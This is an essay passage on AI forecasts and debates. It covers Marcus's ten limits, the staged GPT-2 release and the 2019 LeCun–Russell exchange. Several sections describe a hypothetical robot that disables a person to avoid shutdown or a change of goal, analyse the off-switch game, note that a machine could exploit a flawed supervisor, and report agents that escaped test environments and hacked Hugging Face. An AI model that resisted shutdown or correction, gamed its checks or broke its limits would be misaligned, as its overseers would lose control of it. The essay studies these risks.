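Carey and Garfinkel were right that the trend would end, and it ended before Carey's limits would have forced it to. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 and estimated that training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. If computing power had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero's announcement, the largest training run would by then have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero's, but GPT-3's used only about twice as much. The disappointment Garfinkel expected didn't follow. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples,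 which no earlier program could do as well. This also counts against Brockman's use of the trend, since the largest advance of those years came from using about the same computing power on a different kind of program.

Growth on this scale required a lot of money. In March 2019 Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, announced a company called OpenAI LP, which, unlike the non-profit, could raise capital from investors. On 22 July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and the two companies said the partnership would support building AGI. At Carey's rates, a single training run would have cost that much by early 2021 at the latest. The investment shows that a large company took the plan seriously, but Microsoft also gained a major customer for its cloud computing business, a benefit that did not depend on AGI arriving. From then on OpenAI had a financial reason to sound optimistic about AGI,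 just as Bengio had a reason to calm investors in 2015.

### Marcus's ten limits

Carey and Garfinkel asked how long laboratories could go on adding computing power. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, doubted that more computing power would be enough. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published in January 2018, he listed ten limits of deep learning "thus far" and concluded that researchers would have to combine it with other methods to reach AGI. Synced quotes him as calling deep learning "one tool among many".

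| Limit in 2018 | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Needs enormous amounts of data | Partly. A language model can use a new word after reading one definition, but its training takes trillions of words |
| Transfers poorly to new situations | Partly. One model can handle law, code and translation, but unfamiliar puzzle worlds still cause trouble under standard conditions |
| Has no natural way to handle structure, such as clauses within clauses | Mostly overcome in practice |
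| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Mostly overcome for ordinary texts |
| Isn't transparent | Holds. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but not most of it |
| Doesn't draw on prior knowledge | Mostly overcome for general knowledge, though designers still can't simply insert a fact or a physical law |
| Can't tell causes from correlations | Partly. Models reason well about familiar causes; how far this extends to new ones is in dispute |
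| Presumes a stable world | Holds. A model's knowledge stops at its training unless it can look things up |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Holds. Models still state falsehoods with confidence |
| Is hard to engineer with | Mostly holds. Products depend on it, but nobody can guarantee how a model will behave in new conditions |

Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21. He observed that a person who hears the definition can use the word at once, whereas a deep learning system of the time needed a great many examples. He also asked whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and thought such questions lay largely outside what deep learning could do. Language models now answer them easily. They learned to do so by training on more text, without the separate stores of common-sense knowledge that Marcus recommended.

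Other problems on Marcus's list remain unsolved. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports the problems that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, considered unsolved in April 2026: models don't learn from new experience as people do, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they make basic logical mistakes even though they can solve difficult mathematics. The first is close to Marcus's point about a stable world, and the last is close to his point about trust.

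Marcus's conclusion is harder to judge than his list. The best systems of 2026 combine neural networks with other methods, such as web search, program execution and proof-checking software. He can fairly say that this supports his case for hybrid systems. But the neural network controls which tool is used and when, so these systems rely on deep learning much more than he expected.

### Jordan, Sutton and Brooks

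Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the laboratories were pursuing the wrong goal. In an essay of April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he describes an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy 14 years earlier. A geneticist saw white spots around the baby's heart, said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20, and offered a test with a one-in-300 risk of killing the foetus. Jordan found that the one-in-20 figure came from a British study that used an older machine with a lower resolution, and he concluded that the spots were probably visual noise. The geneticist recalled that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy.

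Jordan used the case to argue that the urgent problem was to build trustworthy systems out of data, computers and people. Such systems need to track where their data came from and whether it still applies. He thought that "human-imitative AI", machines that think like people, was very far off, and that achieving it was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving such problems. A machine that thought like a person would probably have made the geneticist's mistake if given the same scan and statistic.

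Jordan's argument about priorities is good, and hospitals still face the problem he describes. It is less persuasive about whether general intelligence would help, because the error was discovered when one clever person asked where a number came from. A machine that reliably asked such questions would be valuable in every hospital. His argument also doesn't address the danger, since a laboratory can succeed at a goal he considers a distraction.

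Rich Sutton, who was on Alexander's list of researchers who took superintelligence seriously, argued against building human knowledge into AI programs in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short March 2019 essay. He wrote that researchers keep doing this because it helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computers get faster.

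Brooks replied to Sutton within a week with *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. Networks that label photographs work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also collect and label the examples, and try out different network designs. A network needs a great many examples where a child needs a handful, and only rich companies could pay for the computing power. Moore's law was slowing, so Sutton could not count on computers continuing to get cheaper. Brooks's better lesson was to count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

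Sutton has the better record on which methods succeed. Language models contain very little hand-written knowledge of grammar or of the world, and many vision systems have since dropped the built-in feature that Brooks mentioned. But laboratories pay large numbers of experts to write and grade training examples, and the best models are far beyond a university's budget, so Brooks gives the better account of the cost. Neither man says in his essay when superintelligence will arrive. If Sutton is right, laboratories don't need to understand intelligence to build it, which removes one reason for expecting a long wait, but nobody knows how much computing power it would take. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models were a dead end, because they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

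### The release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that had learned to predict the next word in a text by training on about eight million web pages. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and at first released only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-2 was close to AGI or could escape human control. Still, many headlines called the program too dangerous to release, and some reporters reminded readers that Musk had helped found the laboratory.

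Many researchers were angry. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping the program and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. In a blog post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon complained about the alarm over what he saw as an ordinary advance in a familiar line of research. OpenAI had also shown the program to journalists before other researchers could examine it, so outsiders could not check whether it was dangerous.

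OpenAI argued that a release can't be undone, and that waiting would let it watch for misuse and give others time to prepare ways to detect machine-written text. It also wanted laboratories to practise such decisions before they had more capable systems. Waiting was consistent with the Charter, in which OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and it answered part of the objection that Slate Star Codex had raised in 2015. But it was a clear retreat from the promise that everyone would be able to use whatever OpenAI built.

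OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full program on 5 November. By August two graduate students at Brown University had trained a copy of the full program with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding it had delayed others by about six months. In November OpenAI said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Holding back the last stage had made little practical difference, since readers in a survey by Cornell researchers gave the full program's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version.

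The lack of misuse doesn't settle the dispute, because caution may have prevented it or there may have been little danger to begin with. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of harm, since machine-written spam and fake reviews are now common, though later programs produced most of them. But its announcement made GPT-2 sound more formidable than it was, as its critics said. The argument was about what people might do with a text generator, and the public learned nothing from it about how near superintelligence was.

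### What the laboratories claim in late 2026

AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that Legg still gave AGI a 50-50 chance by 2028, although he thought its practical use might be decades away. By the end of 2025 he had divided AGI into stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives the same chance to an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. His 2009 phrase, "roughly human level AGI", could describe either, so his forecast may appear stable partly because he chose the easier meaning. He did propose a demanding test, in which a system would have to pass every typical human task and a team with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a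 weakness.

Hassabis has changed his predicted date for AGI several times. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner. Tom's Guide now reports an estimate of two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He bases this partly on the progress of agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That is a reason to give more weight to his list of unsolved problems, which he has no such motive to exaggerate, though it doesn't make his estimate insincere.

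OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached AGI either, though Altman expects it to do so internally by the end of the year. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, compares the Charter with a set of principles that Altman published in April. The new principles mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, and omit the Charter's promise to stop competing. OpenAI's website still carried the original Charter in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. Legg's estimate of an even chance of minimal AGI within about two years comes close to the Charter's typical trigger for that promise, but OpenAI has not announced that it will stop competing with DeepMind or anyone else.

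## The 2019 exchange between LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador

The laboratories and their critics argued mostly about whether deep learning could produce AGI, and how soon. In the autumn of 2019 several leading researchers argued in public about whether AGI would be dangerous. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, started the argument with an article on 26 September. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often compared to a Nobel Prize for computing, with Bengio and Hinton.

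In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't set them, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that drive. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would have only the goals people gave them. The article cites female Asian elephants as evidence, since they are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants and orangutans do fight over females, but Zador and LeCun think this has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

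The elephants are a good answer to the claim that clever creatures always want power, but Bostrom had never made that claim. His orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, much as Zador and LeCun did. Zador and LeCun didn't address his other thesis, that agents with very different goals have reason to use the same means.

Zador and LeCun did not dismiss superintelligence itself either. They worried about job losses and new weapons, and thought that at worst "armies of superintelligent robots" might fight a third world war, though under human command.

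### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where a long discussion followed. The LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it. A reader named Elliot Olds raised the thesis missing from the article. He wrote that a machine told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown because it can't make money once it is off.

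Stuart Russell, who had answered Etzioni in 2016, turned this into a small decision problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot can expect 0.99 points if it sets out at once and 1 point if it presses the button first. A robot that maximises its score will therefore press the button. Russell argued that this happens without any hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

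The result holds however small the chance of shutdown is, provided that pressing the button has no downside for the robot. Zador disputed that condition, writing that people might retaliate or build robots whose only job was to protect humans, so attacking people would rarely be the best plan. LeCun answered that designers would simply write a safeguard into the objective. The table uses invented numbers to show how each proposal changes the robot's expected score.

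| Version of the problem | Fetch the coffee at once | Block the person first |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking costs nothing | 0.99 | 1 |
| Blocking carries a 5% risk that people destroy the robot | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Designers subtract 10 points for disabling a person | 0.99 | −9 |
| Same penalty, but the robot can lock the door instead | 0.99 | 1 |

Zador and LeCun were right that a risk or a penalty can change the robot's choice. The last row shows why this didn't satisfy Russell's side. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute wrote that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave people alone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid.

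### LeCun's five answers

LeCun had rejected the coffee argument before. In a Facebook post quoted by Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, he wrote that building such a robot would take engineers who were both extremely talented and extremely stupid. When Bengio asked him to respond to Russell, he gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
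2. Nobody sensible would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the goal when the machine behaved badly.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it physically. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

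The first answer works for a robot that fetches a single cup of coffee, but not for one that has to bring coffee every morning. Even the robot fetching one cup may disable someone before it finishes. The virus example shows that an intelligent machine can still be vulnerable, but attacking one computer does little against a program that has copied itself to others. Specialised programs beat general ones at Go, but stopping an opponent that can try anything is not a narrow task. Russell joked that the National Rifle Association would approve of the fifth answer. Bengio took him to mean that armed guard robots could also have the wrong goals.

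LeCun relied most on the second and third answers. He compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Russell replied that engineers leave them out all the time. In what he called the standard model of AI, a designer gives a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues as well as it can.

The third answer is weak because it assumes the machine will let people change its goal. A robot whose only goal is coffee has the same reason to prevent a change of goal as to prevent shutdown, since either could mean less coffee. LeCun thought that controlling machines would be much easier than controlling people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. That is true as long as the machine can't stop them, which Russell doubted.

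LeCun's best reply was that the AI systems of 2019 were trained to meet an objective and then carried out their task without pursuing that objective further. Such a system wouldn't try to stop people from switching it off. He added that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching a goal in the real world. Russell didn't dispute this, but he was asking what would happen if researchers kept the standard model and made the machines more capable.

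### A machine unsure of its goal

Russell had already proposed an alternative in a 2016 *Scientific American* essay, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He suggested building machines that aim to satisfy human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them by watching what people choose. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains why such a machine would not disable its off switch.

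In their game, a robot is considering a plan whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. A rational person presses it only if the plan would do harm. Suppose that the robot gives the plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

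- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting wins by 4 points, because the person's decision tells the robot whether the plan is good. In general, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

*Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)*

where *E* means the expected value. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might help and might also do harm.

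But real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, it will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. They give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

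Russell's remedy is only partial, because a robot that becomes confident about what people want loses its reason to defer to them, which is dangerous if it is wrong. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) describe the robot in this game as "provably beneficial", but the proof covers only the game. In his 2016 essay, Russell more modestly called a good enough solution "feasible but not easy".

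### What was left to disagree about

The best example in the discussion was Facebook. LeCun wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He saw this as ordinary engineering, in which people notice a bad effect and correct it. Russell said that it supported his point, since a competent company had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used. Both were right, because engineers do choose bad objectives, and they can fix them if the damage is bearable and nothing resists the repair. Facebook's software couldn't resist, so we can't infer from it what would happen with a machine that could.

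LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. Climate change is a fair counterexample to the idea that grave dangers must be deliberate, though few scientists expect it to cause human extinction.

By the end, their positions were closer than the insults suggested. LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when harm appears. Zador agreed that giving machines the right values was important and unsolved. LeCun thought the remaining dispute was over the risk of accidentally building a machine that had a goal nobody could change and was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

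Bengio, who in 2015 had worried mainly about the effects of alarm, took a position in between. He thought it was reasonable to expect people to learn to give machines the right goals, but he wasn't sure they would. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not. The number was only an illustration, but in a world of 7.7 billion people, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 7.7 million expected deaths.

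Bengio also found a technical fault in one of LeCun's proposals. LeCun had suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to evade human attempts to set their goals, equally clever systems could set the goals instead. He compared this to generating images with one network that produces pictures and a second that judges them. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the other network ends up repeating the same kind of picture because it scores well. A machine could exploit flaws in an artificial supervisor in much the same way.

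The other disagreement was about when to start work. LeCun wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio thought it was not too early. He pointed out that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes become more harmful and leave less time to react, which is a good objection to LeCun's plan to fix problems as they appear.

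None of the four claimed that superintelligence was close. Bengio said such machines were "not for tomorrow", and Russell had written in 2016 that there were probably decades to prepare.

### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Bengio had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which came out that October. In a 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he understood its arguments but still felt good about his work. At the time, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would benefit from AI long before then.

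ChatGPT changed this, though not immediately. Bengio first looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he concluded that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, apparently through more computing power and longer training or better data rather than any basic change in design. Bengio's papers had argued that deliberate reasoning required ingredients that AI systems still lacked. He now gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years (between 2028 and 2043). This 15-year range is narrower than the 18-year range Shulman had criticised Legg for, and Bengio doesn't show how he arrived at it.

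This evidence is about timing. The argument for danger was the one he had discussed with Russell in 2019, but he had been able to set it aside because the danger seemed far off. He also began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and said he had previously thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. According to Obsolete, a newsletter, he and Bengio were the lead signatories of a statement that month calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority.

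Bengio's post also describes an argument Hinton made in a talk at Cambridge. Computers that run copies of the same program can share what they learn almost instantly, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits a second. A person would need more than 19 years to recite GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, while a fast connection in a data centre could send them in under a second. Hinton concluded that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman. This is a good reason to think machines need not stop at the human level, but sharing knowledge quickly doesn't speed up a slow experiment or affect what a machine's goals would be.

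By late 2026, Hinton and Bengio had both become more urgent in their warnings. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and his personal, untestable estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports Bengio's view that autonomous agents are now the central threat.

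That October, Bengio (2026) admitted in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, that he had played down his colleagues' warnings through "motivated reasoning", because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. The admission is a reason to discount his earlier reassurance, but it doesn't prove that his present fears are right. He also now has a stake in the subject, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI and has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

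### LeCun holds his ground

LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end. AMI Labs depends on that view being correct, or at least on investors accepting it.

The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports LeCun's main evidence, which is that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and no car can drive itself everywhere a person could, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. LeCun grants that language models excel at coding and mathematics, but says the real world is much less predictable than language. His evidence agrees with Brooks's record on robots. It suggests that language models aren't yet as generally intelligent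 as people, but it can't show that they never will be.

LeCun also compares the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a child takes in. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese news report from Kiến Thức, gives the figures. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which at three bytes each is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 115 terabytes (the report says nearly 100). A small child has therefore taken in at least as much data as the model, almost none of it text.

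The comparison shows how much of a child's experience is missing from text. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, since one second of a room looks much like the next, so the totals aren't comparable measures of information. Children who are blind from birth also learn how the world works without any of this visual data. And if only a hundred terabytes of video were missing, laboratories could supply it, so LeCun's argument also depends on the claim that language models can't make good use of such data.

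LeCun is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who isn't deeply concerned about the dangers of AI. Forlini interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed their test environments, which he called leaky and "horribly designed". He considered such incidents "totally preventable".

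That may well be so, and the incidents were nowhere near an existential catastrophe. But Russell had warned about systems that do harm while doing what someone asked. LeCun argued in 2019 that people clever enough to build very powerful machines wouldn't be foolish enough to leave out safeguards, yet by his own account one of the world's leading laboratories had built bad ones.

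## Earlier waves of promise and disappointment in AI

Researchers who thought in the 2010s that superintelligence was far off could point to a long record of AI pioneers promising too much. Twice since the 1950s, excitement about AI had ended in funding cuts and lost interest, known as an AI winter, and many expected a third. But later accounts have often distorted the pioneers' best-known promises, and the sceptics of those years made mistakes too.

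### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

AI took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who had taken part, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had machines that could think, learn and create. He said that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Allen Newell was Simon's closest collaborator, and both later won the Turing Award.

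They gave no date for machines with the full range of the human mind, but they made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s, though people had posed the problem |
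| A computer will write music that critics consider of real aesthetic value | Missed, and hard to score; in 1997 an audience in Oregon took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Missed; many psychologists use computer models, but most theories don't take this form |

Simon admitted to his audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his examples. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with a colleague, found proofs in logic. Others designed small electric motors, played draughts fairly well or composed music in the style of Palestrina. Each program did one small task, and Simon assumed that the same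 methods would work on harder ones.

Chess mattered because many AI pioneers thought it contained the essence of intelligence. If that had been true, a machine that played like a champion would have been close to human ability in everything else. Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else, which refuted the idea.

Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist who wanted the reference, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He did concede that his date for chess was off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopaedia note. He foresaw better than most people of his time what computers would eventually do, but the predictions were striking because of their dates,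 and none of the four came true on time.

### Two unreliable quotations

Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays. By 2016, Muehlhauser was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was considering how much to spend on AI risk. He traced the forecast to a 1960 essay (Muehlhauser, 2016), so the twenty years ended in 1980.

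Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to describe the jobs people would keep: manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Simon was using the economic principle of comparative advantage, which is also the theme of *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). On this principle, people will do whatever machines are *relatively* worst at, even if machines can do everything. This description therefore shows that Simon didn't expect mass unemployment, but it does little to soften his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

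The other quotation is more doubtful. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In it, Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Other researchers reportedly found this a little optimistic and thought it would take 15 years.

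Minsky denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said Darrach had made up the quotation. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, although the article describes the robot rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform. Muehlhauser also found that Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore not reliable evidence of what Minsky believed, though he may have said something like it.

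In a 1967 book, Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". That prediction was wrong by any ordinary definition of a generation. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Darrach's article also outlines the argument of Bostrom's book. The MIT researchers foresee a computer that designs a better computer, and so on indefinitely. Minsky worries that the process could get out of control and that nobody could safely unplug a machine that ran a country's economy or defences. The quotations are as unreliable as the rest of the article, but a mass-market magazine had described intelligence explosions and the difficulty of switching off such machines 44 years before Musk and Hawking did.

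### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire in 2012, had been attacking AI since 1965, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He saw the same pattern of quick success on simple tasks and then diminishing returns in translation, chess and problem solving. Researchers took the first success as a step towards intelligence, and he compared this to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. He thought people notice the relevant move in chess, or the right meaning of a word, without checking the other possibilities against rules, and nobody knew how to program that.

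AI researchers mostly ignored the report or mocked it. Dreyfus had made fun of how badly computers played chess, and they enjoyed seeing him lose to an MIT program called Mac Hack in 1967. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was careless in his wording, often writing that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with explicit rules. The difference turned out to matter because neural networks also run on digital computers but don't depend on such rules. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes both Dreyfus's criticism and the Dartmouth conference among its case studies.

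Some insiders also had doubts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had attended the Dartmouth workshop, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components would work together and no single part would have a job that anyone could describe. This describes a modern neural network fairly well. He was also right when he wrote two years later that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within the next decade or two.

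The British government's research council asked an outsider, the mathematician James Lighthill, to review the field. In his 1973 report he accepted the value of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he found the work meant to connect the two, especially building robots, disappointing. He put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks four moves ahead for each side faces 35⁸ sequences, more than two trillion. Real-world problems involve far more choices than chess, and methods that worked on toy problems failed on them.

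John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that Lighthill had overlooked AI as a science in its own right, the study of how any system solves problems. His reply was reasonable but didn't answer the complaint that the programs failed on realistic problems. The government used Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

Failed promises were only part of the cause. In the United States, Congress had required the military's research agency to fund projects with a clear military use, which hurt many kinds of basic research. Historians also don't agree that there was a general winter. Nils Nilsson, one of the scientists behind Shakey, calls the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

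A 1972 survey suggests that researchers were more divided than the famous quotations imply, even at the height of what people now remember as an age of wild optimism. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, about 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second, on any demanding definition, by 2022, while the third and largest group has been right so far.

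### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

In the early 1980s companies became excited about expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

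This boom was mainly about narrow products, not human-level AI. Companies and governments expected too much of those products, while researchers had learned from the 1960s to promise less. Muehlhauser reports that the people who gathered past forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

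Senior researchers saw the danger early. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference, near the height of the boom. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing "deep unease" among those with more than about four years in the field. He feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster, and urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. According to *A History of AI*, he asked the audience to imagine that within five years the big strategic projects had led nowhere and the start-ups had all failed. One of the panellists, John McDermott, had written R1, so the warning came partly from someone who had taken part in the boom.

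Much of what they feared happened. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many AI programs collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. Many companies kept using expert systems, but people stopped calling them AI, and for years some researchers avoided the term when they applied for funding.

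McDermott hoped his warning would prevent the event, so it would be unfair to call it a forecast with a date. Still, it was better founded than Simon's predictions, because he only had to compare what customers expected with what the programs of the time could do, without knowing how hard intelligence was.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

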